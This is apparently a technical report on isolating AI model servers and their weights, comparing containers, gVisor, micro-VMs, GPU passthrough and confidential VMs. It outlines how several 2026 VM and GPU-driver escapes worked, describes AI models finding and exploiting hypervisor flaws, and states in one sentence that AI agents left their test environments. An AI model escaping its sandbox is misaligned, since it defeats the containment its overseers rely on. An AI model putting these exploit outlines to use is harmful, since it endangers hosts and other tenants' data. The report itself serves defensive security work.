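In a micro-VM, Bob's programs run on a Linux kernel that no other user shares. KVM, part of the host's kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to run the micro-VM as a guest, and takes over whenever the guest does something that needs the hypervisor. A virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process on the host, sets up the guest's memory and emulates its few devices, such as a disk and a network card.

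Firecracker is a monitor that AWS designed for running many customers' containers and functions on shared machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its default filter allows 55 system calls. Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process further. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone escapes from the micro-VM. Kata Containers is for operators who already use container tools. It starts each container in its own virtual machine and works with several monitors.

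When a program inside a micro-VM reads a file, it calls the guest's kernel, which checks permissions and looks in its page cache, as on any Linux machine. If the data is there, the guest's kernel returns it without calling the host. Otherwise, the guest's disk driver puts a request in memory shared with the monitor. The monitor reads the matching part of a disk image on the host and puts the data into the guest's memory. The host's kernel handles only positions in one large file, not the names, permissions or directories that the program uses.

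Firecracker used the same 13 kinds of host call in both of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests. gVisor's Sentry used 33 in one and 41 in the other, and the container used 57 and 62.

The second kernel also has its own page cache. gVisor's developers point out that this can waste memory by storing the same data twice. It also creates another copy of the weights to protect. If the host decrypts Alice's one-terabyte file, the host's cache and the guest's can each hold up to 1 TB of plaintext. Decrypting inside the guest leaves only ciphertext in the host's cache.

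Micro-VMs also start more slowly. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system called Edera, reports start-up times of 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. The Firecracker figure includes the software that runs a container inside the micro-VM, so the monitor alone may well be faster. Copying memory was noticeably slower in gVisor and Firecracker than in the other systems. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata had the lowest throughput at almost all file sizes in a web-server test on Arm processors.

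Two extra seconds will noticeably slow a service that starts a new sandbox for every snippet of code. They matter less for a server that loads large weights. Loading 1 TB of weights from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second takes 200 seconds, so starting Alice's server in Firecracker instead of Docker would add about 1% to the wait.

### gVisor or a micro-VM

The system calls in the table are those that Docker's default filter, the Sentry's filter and Firecracker's filter allow. The host details come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who ran 28 checks of whether a program can read facts about the host, such as its processor model. They ran the container checks on Daytona, whose settings are weak.

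| | Container (runc) | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the program's system calls | Host's kernel | Sentry | Guest's kernel |
| System calls to the host that the filter allows | 361 | 84 | 55 |
| Host details revealed, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| CVE entries, May 2024 to May 2026 | 4, all escapes | 3, no escapes | 2: one escape, one potential escape |
| Time to start a container | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.4 s |

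The container revealed details such as the host's kernel version, processor microcode revision and disk serial numbers. An attacker can use the versions to work out which fixes the host lacks. The serial numbers could let Bob recognise a host that he has used before.

Containers are the weakest of the three on every security measure. It is less clear whether gVisor or micro-VMs are more secure. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata because the host's kernel still handles some of gVisor's system calls, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) gives much the same reason. gVisor's developers dispute that virtual machines are inherently safer, noting that emulating a device can be more complex than answering a simple system call.

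A guest can trigger KVM's code just by doing things inside its virtual machine. The monitor makes no system call when this happens, so no seccomp filter on the monitor applies. Counting system calls, which seems to favour Firecracker with 55 against 84, leaves out this important route.

The probability $p$ that a tenant escapes can be split up accordingly. Let $p_m$ be the probability that Bob takes over the monitor, $p_j$ the probability that he then gets from the confined monitor to the rest of the host, and $p_k$ the probability that he finds a flaw in the host's kernel that the guest can reach directly. If all of these are small and independent:

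$$p \approx p_m\,p_j + p_k$$

With invented values of 5%, 10% and 1%, the total is 1.5%, and two thirds of it comes from the kernel. A perfect monitor would only reduce the total to 1%. The escapes that researchers published in 2026 suggest that $p_k$ deserves more attention than it gets in descriptions of micro-VMs, which focus mostly on the monitor's memory-safe language, short device list and jailer.

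### Escapes from virtual machines in 2026

Firecracker had no published escape before 2026. In January, AWS disclosed CVE-2026-1386, a flaw in the jailer, Firecracker's second line of defence, that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described an error in one of Firecracker's two ways of connecting virtual devices. An attacker with root rights in the guest could write outside the intended memory, crash the monitor and potentially run code on the host. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and the affected feature is off by default. AWS said none of its services were affected.

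A flaw in the virtual disk of Cloud Hypervisor, another micro-VM monitor, followed in May. Cloud Hypervisor's default configuration was vulnerable, and the project warned in its advisory of a full escape from guest to host. Both monitors are written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but such programs still contain sections where the compiler doesn't enforce the safety rules.

The flaws in KVM were worse, because they led straight to the host's kernel. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026), published in June, describes the first publicly known escape from KVM on Arm processors, which gave the guest root rights on the host. In July, Kim demonstrated Januscape, an escape that works on both Intel and AMD processors. The flaw it exploits had been in KVM since 2010, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. It is in old code that most hosts now use only if they allow nested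 virtualization (virtual machines inside virtual machines). Kim's *Zapscape* describes another escape through the same part of KVM that also threatens hosts with nested virtualization.

Operators can block this route by disabling nested virtualization if they don't need it, but some products leave it on. Two months before Januscape became public, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis, a Cloud Hypervisor-based sandbox for AI agents, made nested virtualization available to guest programs by default.

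PwnEscape, disclosed in October, didn't depend on nested virtualization. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a competition run by Vercel, a cloud company whose sandbox uses Firecracker. The flaw was in the host kernel's network code, which processes the packets that guests send, and not in Firecracker or KVM. The kernel checked a packet, altered it according to instructions from the guest, and still relied on the earlier check, so it could send the guest pieces of the host's memory. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced the error to 2008.

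Reports differ on how far the attack got. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quoted a bounty notice that described an escape to the host with access to other tenants' data. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* later reported that Vercel had confirmed a leak of host memory on its production machines, but that the researchers had taken full control only of machines in their own lab. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported that those lab machines ran Firecracker as root without the jailer, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over the process. The jailer may not have been enough against this flaw, because the exploit could already read and write the host's memory, and a thief who can read the memory that holds Alice's weights can steal them without running any code on the host.

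AWS said its main cloud services were unaffected. Everyone else with an exposed host had to install a new kernel and reboot, because no change inside a guest could fix the problem. The fix entered the main Linux kernel on 14 October, but iTnews reported that SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on their own fixes at the end of the month.

These escapes support the gVisor developers' argument that a virtual machine is only as safe as the host code it can reach. They don't show that gVisor is safer, because gVisor also passes packets to the host's network code and researchers had more reason to attack KVM. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, and Vercel offered prizes of up to $1 million in total. A short list of known flaws can mean that few people have looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank libkrun, a monitor with no CVE entries, because they had found no sign that its developers or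 academics test it systematically. On this evidence, gVisor and micro-VMs are close enough in security that the choice between them should depend on compatibility, settings and speed of patching.

A virtual machine also can't protect what the host shares with it. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI escaped the virtual machine that runs Anthropic's Claude Cowork on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, they used a Linux flaw to become root inside the guest, then reached the Mac's files through a shared folder that gave the guest read and write access to the entire host. If a model server needs a folder from the host, the operator should share only the one with the weights and make it read-only.

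### Flaws found with AI

AI systems helped find several of these flaws, which may change how much trust a long record deserves. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor used in production. The error let a malicious guest write into the memory of a process on the host, but the model couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues don't name the monitor. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting CVE-2026-5747, but its bulletin doesn't mention the use of a model.

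Other researchers got further. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how a team asked Claude to look for an escape from QEMU, a widely used monitor with many emulated devices. After a few more prompts, Claude had found one in the virtual graphics device and written a program that ran code on the host. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for PwnEscape. Clubic reports that the search took three days and cost less than $700 in model queries, and that people steered the work and checked the results.

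The $700 figure leaves out the researchers' time. Carlini and colleagues also warn, about a similar figure of their own, that the cost of a successful run makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Still, $700 is 1.4% of the $50,000 that Vercel paid for the flaw. At that price, attackers can afford to search old code that was never worth an expert's time. Defenders can run the same searches, and AWS had a fixed version of Firecracker ready when it published its bulletin. But attackers need only one flaw, and a fix protects nobody until the operator installs it. AI agents also left their test environments in 2026, so an escape no longer requires a human attacker.

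Running for sixteen or eighteen years without a known escape used to be some evidence that code was safe, but the Januscape and PwnEscape vulnerabilities had been in the kernel for about that long. Operators choosing a sandbox now should expect more such discoveries and ask how quickly they can update the kernel on each host.

### Leaks through the processor

Two programs on the same machine still share a processor, even if each runs in a perfect sandbox. To save time, processors guess which instructions come next and start on them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its caches. Another program may be able to work out secret data from these traces by timing its own memory accesses.

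VMScape is an attack of this kind on ordinary virtual machines. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in September 2025 and presented the full paper, *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026), at a security conference in May 2026. The attack works because affected processors don't fully separate a guest's influence on these guesses from the host's. Processor makers had already protected the host's kernel, but a guest could still influence the guesses made while the monitor was running. According to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, the attack affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake generation, and the researchers used it to read memory from the QEMU process at 32 bytes per second. Linux now clears the processor's stored predictions before it returns from the guest to the monitor, which typically reduces performance by about 1%.

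gVisor isn't a way around this. Its developers state that for hardware attacks "there is little defense that gVisor can provide". They add that virtual machines can make matters worse. With L1TF, an older processor flaw, they know of no mitigation that stops a program in one virtual machine from attacking another on the same processor core. A provider can avoid that case by never letting two customers share a core.

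What can a thief get at VMScape's speed? A typical encryption key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Suppose that a leak at this rate could also reach Alice's weights, which VMScape itself has not shown:

$$\frac{32\ \text{B}}{32\ \text{B/s}} = 1\ \text{s}, \qquad \frac{10^{12}\ \text{B}}{32\ \text{B/s}} = 3.1 \times 10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 990\ \text{years}$$

At 32 bytes per second, reading the key takes one second and reading the weights takes about 990 years. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting a disk-encryption key took longer in practice, about 18 minutes. That is enough time to read some 35,000 bytes, so the attack must have spent nearly all of it on something else, presumably finding the key.

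Slow leaks therefore threaten keys much more than weights. But a thief with the key and a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the weights, and copying the file from storage may take only hours. Alice can reduce this risk by decrypting the file inside the guest, so that the monitor never holds the key in memory.

The 990-year estimate is also for one leak on one machine. An attacker who could read a different part of the weights on each of 1,000 hosts serving the same model would need about a year. That is still a long time for an attack to go unnoticed and unpatched, but it is conceivable.

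Software flaws can leak much faster. PwnEscape revealed about 32 bytes per packet. If a guest could send 100,000 such packets per second (an illustrative rate), it would receive 1 TB in about three and a half days. The basic attack returned whatever was next to the packet in memory, so most of that terabyte would be repeats and useless data. The more advanced version let the attacker choose what to read, so the size of the weights would offer much less protection against it.

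### Matching the sandbox to the machine

If Alice runs only her own model server on the machine, she needs to contain an attacker who takes over that server. A container with a user namespace, a non-root user and a working seccomp filter is a reasonable minimum. gVisor is better if the server can run in it. Both help protect the host and any other models on it, but they don't protect the weights the server has already loaded or stop the host's administrator.

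Running code written by other people or by an AI model is riskier. Such code should run in gVisor or a micro-VM, preferably on a different machine from the weights. Model services often run code for users, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and this doesn't have to happen on the machine that holds the model. If the code escapes on a separate host, there are no weights in that host's memory, and the attacker would still have to break into the model server over the network. Given how many escapes became public in 2026, using a separate machine probably matters more than the choice between gVisor and Firecracker.

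A cloud provider that sells space on shared machines can't separate its customers this way without giving each a whole host. A micro-VM suits this case best, because customers expect a complete Linux system and gVisor can't run everything. The provider should use the jailer and leave nested virtualization off. It must also be able to reboot hosts at short notice, which means moving or interrupting whatever runs on them.

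The version of an engine that a product installs can matter more than which engine it is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had fixes ready on the day each flaw was published, but some products built on such engines took much longer to adopt fixes. In May 2026, Arrakis was still installing a version of Cloud Hypervisor it had adopted in February 2025, and operators of E2B's hosted service, which uses Firecracker, could not see which version they were getting.

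## Giving a sandboxed model server a GPU

The sandboxes compared so far work by keeping programs away from most of the host's kernel. A model server needs GPUs, and giving it access to them exposes part of the kernel again.

A program uses an NVIDIA GPU through device files, which connect it to the GPU's driver. It opens one of these files and sends commands with the ioctl system call. Most system calls do one job, but the effect of ioctl depends on the device. The program passes a number that selects a command, usually with the address of a data structure that holds the details, and the driver interprets both. A filter that allows ioctl on a GPU therefore exposes a second set of calls, the driver's commands. NVIDIA's driver runs in the host's kernel, so a flaw in any of these commands can give an attacker the kernel's privileges.

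The GPU driver mostly does setup. Once the driver has set up the memory, the model server can write instructions where the GPU will fetch them, without making a system call. The GPU can also read and write main memory without going through the processor, a method called direct memory access (DMA). The page tables that keep ordinary processes apart don't apply to these accesses. The GPU has its own page tables, which the driver writes.

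An operator can leave the GPU driver in the host's kernel and let the workload send it commands, as containers and gVisor do. The operator can also move the driver into a virtual machine, which then controls the GPU, a device that can access memory directly.

### Containers and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

A container starts without any GPU device files. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds them, along with the driver's libraries. The security company Wiz describes the steps for Docker:

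1. Docker calls the toolkit's own program instead of runc. This program adds a hook (an extra step to run during start-up) to the container's definition and passes the definition to runc.
2. runc begins to set up the container, then runs the hook.
3. The hook runs on the host and mounts the GPU's device files, libraries and tools into the container's file tree.
4. runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the container's program.

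In the third step, a program on the host handles files from the container's image before many of the restrictions are in place. The runc flaws of November 2025 arose from much the same situation.

In September 2024, Wiz found a flaw in this step, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit looked up the paths of certain library files in the image, checked that they stayed inside the container, and mounted them later. A malicious image could change what a path pointed to between the check and the mount, causing the toolkit to mount the host's entire file system into the container. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the bypass is tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed both.

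The mounted file system was read-only, but Wiz's researchers got around this by using Docker's control socket on the host to start a privileged container. If the host's file system decrypts the weights, a thief can read them from the mount without that second step.

The flaw affected Docker, containerd and CRI-O, three common programs for running containers. At some cloud providers, it allowed Wiz to take over a whole cluster shared by several customers. It also affected gVisor, because the toolkit mounts files on the host and gVisor then makes them available to the program inside the sandbox. With gVisor on some Linux distributions, the attack through Docker's socket didn't work without changes. Setups that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way to describe devices to a container, avoided the faulty code.

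CDI didn't protect against the next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which the same researchers disclosed in July 2025 and named NVIDIAScape. One of the toolkit's hooks ran with the host's privileges but inherited environment variables from the container's image. Some of these variables control which libraries a program loads, so an image could run its own code as root on the host. The researchers estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable version of the toolkit. In versions before 1.17.5, the flaw affected only setups that used CDI. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

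An attacker must control an image to exploit either flaw, so, like the runc flaws, they mainly threaten providers that run strangers' images. Wiz concluded that a container should not be the only barrier between tenants, and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine.

### Flaws in the driver

Once the container is running, the toolkit is no longer involved and the program communicates directly with the driver. Even a trusted image can then be a risk if an attacker takes over the model server.

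In October 2025 the security company Quarkslab published two flaws in NVIDIA's open kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs in the Linux kernel. CVE-2025-23300 let a program make a driver call crash halfway, and CVE-2025-23280 caused the driver to keep using memory that the crashed call had freed. A program without special privileges could combine the two to read and write kernel memory. NVIDIA released fixes the same month.

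An attacker who takes over Alice's containerised model server could therefore take over the host too, and get the weights of any other model on the machine and any keys in its memory. A seccomp filter gives little protection because the server must be able to send commands to the driver.

### gVisor's nvproxy

gVisor normally answers a program's system calls itself, but it can't answer GPU commands without reimplementing NVIDIA's driver. Its component nvproxy forwards them instead. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the Sentry copies the command's data from the program's memory into its own, replaces memory addresses and file handles that would make no sense to the host, and makes the same call to the host's driver.

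Nvproxy forwards only commands on an approved list, which gVisor's developers compiled by running many GPU programs and recording which commands those programs used. It offers three kinds of device file: one for the driver as a whole, one for each GPU, and one for unified memory, which lets the processor and the GPU use the same addresses. By default, it allows only the driver's computing and basic management functions, not those for graphics or video.

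Two separate mechanisms check the list. The Sentry's seccomp filter, which the host's kernel enforces, blocks any ioctl whose number is not approved. But one approved number covers a large family of control commands, and the command is inside the data structure, which a seccomp filter can't read. So gVisor's *package nvproxy* has separate lists for ioctl numbers and control commands, and the Sentry has to check the commands. If Bob takes over the Sentry, the filter still blocks unapproved numbers, but he can probably send any control command.

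The Sentry's own check also had gaps. In gVisor pull request 12921, the contributor ibondarenko1 points out that the Sentry has a specific handler for each of 183 known control commands but let through two other groups without inspecting their content. One was an older family of commands, identified by a bit in the command number, and the other was the commands of one class of driver object. A program could use them to send up to 1 MB of arbitrary data to the host's driver. The pull request would make nvproxy reject both groups. This isn't a demonstrated escape, because an attacker would also need a flaw in the code that handles the data. The repository lists the change as open, so an operator's version of gVisor may not include it.

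gVisor's developers warn that if the driver has a flaw in a command that nvproxy forwards, a program in gVisor can exploit it. gVisor offers the device files of both modules in which Quarkslab found flaws, so an attack of that kind would depend on whether nvproxy forwards the particular commands. Nvproxy also doesn't validate the memory that a program sets aside for the GPU's direct access. According to gVisor's design document, the GPU itself requests missing pages of unified memory, and the Sentry can't intercept those requests. The Sentry therefore has to map the device's memory straight into the program, as an ordinary container would. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) states that for code running on the GPU, the driver and the hardware enforce isolation, not gVisor.

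gVisor still protects the rest of the kernel. An attacker who takes over the model server's web server, file parsers or any of its many libraries faces the same obstacles as before, except at the driver. Perot gives the example of model files in Python's Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when loaded, a risk for anyone who serves other people's models. The server also loses little speed, because most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead.

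The main practical difficulty is keeping the driver up to date. NVIDIA can change the layout of its commands in any release, so each version of gVisor works only with specific driver versions, the ones that Google's Kubernetes service offers. An operator who wants to install a security fix from NVIDIA may have to wait until gVisor supports it. One option makes gVisor treat an unsupported driver as a supported one, but the developers don't support its use. Hardware support is also limited, and in July 2025 the package's documentation listed the T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100. If Alice has B200s, she should check that a current version of gVisor supports them before planning to use it.

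### Giving a virtual machine the whole GPU

With passthrough, the host gives an entire GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* states that only the driver inside that virtual machine accesses the GPU. This large driver runs in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits it takes over only the guest.

The guest also gains control of a device with direct memory access, however. Without further protection, Bob could tell his GPU to copy any part of the host's memory, including Alice's weights, and the processor's second set of page tables wouldn't stop him because the request doesn't pass through them. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) closes this gap. It is a part of the processor that translates every memory address a device uses, with tables that the host's kernel writes. Setting up passthrough on Linux goes roughly like this:

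1. The administrator switches on the IOMMU in the machine's firmware and in the host's operating system, both of which OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests* lists as requirements.
2. The host's NVIDIA driver releases the GPU, and a small driver named vfio-pci takes it over. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* advises disabling NVIDIA's monitoring services on the host first, since they can hold on to the GPU.
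3. The virtual machine monitor tells the kernel which memory belongs to the guest. The kernel enters only those pages in the IOMMU's tables for this GPU.
4. The guest starts, finds the GPU and loads its own NVIDIA driver.

If Bob now asks his GPU to read an address outside his virtual machine's memory, the IOMMU finds no entry and blocks the access.

The IOMMU can't always separate neighbouring devices, because some can exchange data without going through it. Linux puts such devices in one group, which ArchWiki defines as the smallest set of devices that can be passed to a virtual machine. ArchWiki warns that on some mainboards, the GPU's slot is in the same group as the GPU. Operators should therefore check the groups before they split a machine's GPUs between tenants. Cloud customers who run virtual machines inside a rented one need the rented machine to have a virtual IOMMU. Without it,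 an inner virtual machine with a passed-through device could reach all of the rented machine's memory.

The IOMMU also doesn't protect Alice from the host's administrator, because it restricts the GPU's access to main memory and not the host's access to the GPU. The host's kernel writes the IOMMU's tables and can map part of the GPU's memory into its own address space. Passthrough improves the protection between tenants but doesn't reduce the administrator's access unless the GPU runs in a confidential mode.

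### Firecracker and other monitors

Firecracker 1.16.0, released in 2026, has no GPU passthrough. Its release notes mention adding virtual disks, memory devices and network cards to a running micro-VM, but not physical devices. Firecracker's developers are working on GPU passthrough. A plan for the project lists using a single physical GPU among its minimum goals, and pull request 5870 contains basic passthrough with tests on real hardware. Operators can check for the feature in the release notes of the version they install.

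Passthrough conflicts with Firecracker's purpose. Firecracker's website advertises only five emulated devices, an overhead below 5 MiB per micro-VM, and thousands of micro-VMs on one server. Part of this density comes from allocating guests more memory in total than the host has, which works because most guests don't use all of theirs. With passthrough, a GPU can access any page of its guest's memory at any moment, so the host has to reserve all of that memory from the start. This hardly matters for a model server like Alice's, which needs most of the machine anyway.

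Anyone who wants a GPU in a small virtual machine today can use a monitor other than Firecracker. The release notes for Cloud Hypervisor 52.0 describe passthrough through a newer Linux interface, and the same release fixes the virtual-disk escape that the project disclosed in May 2026. Kata Containers has guides for passthrough and for sharing NVIDIA GPUs, and the passthrough guide uses QEMU. QEMU emulates many more devices than Firecracker, so an operator who chooses it should switch off the devices that the server doesn't need.

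### Sharing one GPU between tenants

Alice's trillion-parameter model fills eight GPUs, leaving no room for other users. Smaller models leave spare capacity, which providers want to sell. They can let containers take turns on the same GPU, with the driver keeping the tenants' memory separate. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs into up to seven partitions, each with its own share of the memory and computing units. gVisor doesn't provide the device files used mainly to control these partitions.

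NVIDIA sells vGPU, which gives several virtual machines direct access to one GPU at the same time. It requires NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager on the host, which passthrough doesn't need, and a flaw in the manager could expose every tenant on the GPU. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) describes an experimental project that also shares a GPU between virtual machines without passthrough. The host presumably has to run the driver for all of them, which would bring back the exposure that passthrough removes.

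A program may be able to read data that another program left on a shared GPU. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Sorensen and Khlaaf of Trail of Bits, showed that GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear their local memory, a small, fast store on the chip, between programs. On one AMD card, a program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data from each query another user sent to a 7-billion-parameter model, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Apple fixed the problem in some of its newer chips, and AMD announced an optional driver mode that clears the memory. The researchers didn't find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs.

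Sharing a GPU can expose weights even if tenants use it one after the other. When Alice gives back a rented GPU, her weights may still be in its memory, and the next tenant, who controls the whole device, might be able to read them. She should ask whether the provider wipes the memory between customers, and she can overwrite it herself before giving the GPU back.

GPUs also leak information through their performance counters, which developers use to find out why a program is slow. Researchers showed in 2018 that one program could use these counters to infer facts about another program's neural network, such as its number of neurons. An attacker learns something about the model's architecture, but not its weights. Citing the 2018 work, luiscape (2026) added profiling to nvproxy as a function that the operator has to allow explicitly.

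### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Rapidly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if those rows belong to another program. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in main memory since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on an NVIDIA GPU, flipping eight bits on an A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory.

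With a single flip, they reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to below 1%. The format of the numbers explains why one bit can do so much damage. A 16-bit floating-point number has five bits for its exponent, and the highest of them is worth 16. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{16}$, so a typical small weight becomes enormous:

$$0.01 \times 2^{16} \approx 655$$

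This ruins a model but doesn't steal it. Three attacks published in April 2026, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, are more dangerous for weights because they flip bits in the GPU's own page tables. A program can then point its page-table entries at other users' memory and read it, including another tenant's weights. The first two attacks also took over the host through its main memory when the IOMMU was off, which is the default on many machines. *GPUBreach* gained root access on the host even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver then trusted.

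NVIDIA responded to *GPUHammer* by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit in memory, and referred users to that advice again in 2026. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow models by up to 10%, according to Lin and colleagues. ECC may also fail if an attacker flips several bits close together.

The successful attacks used cards with GDDR6 memory. Large data-centre GPUs use HBM instead, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on one of these, the A100. Recent data-centre models also have ECC on by default. The risk is therefore greatest for providers who share workstation cards between tenants. Giving each tenant a whole GPU by passthrough removes most of this risk, because the GPU's memory holds no other tenant's data and the driver that *GPUBreach* attacks runs in the tenant's own virtual machine.

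### What each choice exposes

A provider who rents GPUs to strangers should use passthrough with the IOMMU on and one tenant per GPU. On a machine that runs only Alice's server, gVisor with nvproxy is a reasonable choice if it supports her hardware, and a container may be enough if she keeps the toolkit and the driver up to date. In every setup in the table, the model server and the GPU's firmware can also read the weights in GPU memory.

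| Choice | Host code that the workload can reach | Who else can read the GPU's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Container with the Container Toolkit | The toolkit during start-up; the host's NVIDIA driver; the kernel calls that the container's filter allows | The host's driver, kernel and administrator |
| gVisor with nvproxy | The toolkit during start-up, where gVisor uses it; the approved commands of the host's NVIDIA driver; the calls that the Sentry's filter allows | The host's driver, kernel and administrator |
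| Virtual machine with passthrough | KVM, the monitor and the host's small vfio-pci driver, with the IOMMU limiting direct memory access | The guest's kernel and driver; the host's kernel and administrator; the next tenant, if nobody wipes the memory |
| Virtual machines sharing a GPU through vGPU | KVM, the monitor and NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager | The guest's kernel and driver; the manager; the host's kernel and administrator; another tenant who exploits a flaw in the manager |
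| Containers taking turns on one GPU | As for a single container | As for a single container; another tenant who exploits the driver or, on vulnerable cards, flips bits in the page tables |
| Firecracker 1.16.0 | No GPU passthrough | Not applicable |

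## Shielding weights from the host with confidential VMs and GPUs

Passthrough gives Alice a GPU of her own, but the host's administrator can still copy her weights from main memory while the server loads them and from GPU memory afterwards. To prevent this, Alice needs both a confidential VM, which blocks the host's access to the VM's part of main memory, and a GPU in confidential mode, which does the same for GPU memory.

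### Memory encryption and page ownership

In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back, so the weights are in plaintext only inside the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine on the processor chip applies. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the hypervisor can't access the slots that hold such keys, and that the keys disappear when the VM shuts down.

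Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from moving memory around. Without knowing the key, the hypervisor could swap two encrypted pages (blocks of memory, usually 4 KB each) or put back an old copy of a page. Alice's server would then work with stale or misplaced data, and an attacker might be able to use this to make it reveal something. The hardware therefore also has to track who owns each page.

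AMD SEV-SNP tracks page ownership in one large table, the reverse map table. Each entry records which virtual machine owns a page and the address that machine uses for it. The hypervisor still writes the page tables that map the guest's memory to physical pages, but the processor checks the guest's accesses to private memory against the reverse map table. If the hypervisor changes an entry, the guest can't use the page until the guest's kernel confirms the page. A kernel that confirms each address only once will detect if the hypervisor later puts a different page there.

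Intel TDX assigns much of this work to the TDX module, a program signed by Intel that the hypervisor can't read or change. The module writes the page tables for the guest's private memory, and the hypervisor must call it to add or remove a page. The processor also stores a bit for every 64 bytes of memory to show whether they belong to a confidential VM. AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine similarly sits beneath the hypervisor, but AWS both signs that program and runs the host.

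Suppose the administrator of Alice's host wants a page that contains some of her weights:

1. The administrator looks up where the page is in physical memory. This is easy, because the hypervisor chose the location.
2. The administrator maps the page into a program on the host. With an ordinary virtual machine, the program could now read the weights.
3. The program reads the page. The request comes from the host, so the processor doesn't decrypt the data with Alice's key. On an AMD processor the program gets ciphertext, which the latest generation can hide as well. On an Intel processor the ownership bit doesn't match, and the program gets zeros.
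4. The administrator tries to overwrite the page instead. An AMD processor blocks the write. An Intel processor lets it through, but reports an error when Alice's server next reads the data, and her virtual machine stops.
5. The administrator tries to give the page to another virtual machine. The TDX module refuses. On AMD the hypervisor can reassign the page, but the other machine has a different key and reads only noise.

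A memory dump or snapshot fails in the same way as the read in step 3. The administrator could still start Alice's virtual machine with altered software, which attestation is meant to reveal, or attack the protection itself.

A confidential VM also has to exchange data with the outside, so its kernel marks some pages as shared. The host and its devices can read these pages, so software in the guest has to encrypt whatever it puts there. Gu and colleagues name the usual methods, TLS for network traffic and LUKS for disks. When Alice's server loads its weights file, the ciphertext arrives in shared pages, and the guest copies it to private memory and decrypts it there. The host's page cache therefore holds only ciphertext, and the guest's page cache is in memory that the processor encrypts.

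### Extending the protection to a GPU

The processor treats an ordinary GPU as an untrusted device and lets it reach only the shared pages. The host could still access weights on such a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with its Hopper GPUs, creates a protected region in GPU memory and an encrypted channel between that region and the confidential VM. This mode works only with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor.

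NVIDIA publishes few details of the mode. Gu and colleagues pieced together how it works from patents, talks and their own monitoring of the driver, on a server with AMD processors and H100 GPUs. Start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The operator switches the mode on and resets the GPU, because the setting takes effect only after a reset.
2. The GPU boots securely. Starting from code fixed in the chip, each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Some of this firmware comes with the driver and passes through unprotected memory, where the host could alter it, so the check is necessary.
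3. The GPU sets up a firewall that blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the protected region, which takes up most of GPU memory.
4. The driver in the confidential VM and a small processor on the GPU carry out a key exchange. Both end up with the same secret, which someone who only listens on the PCIe link can't work out. On an H100 they derive 44 session keys from it, with separate keys for each direction and purpose.
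5. Software in the confidential VM checks the GPU's attestation and then allows it to accept work.

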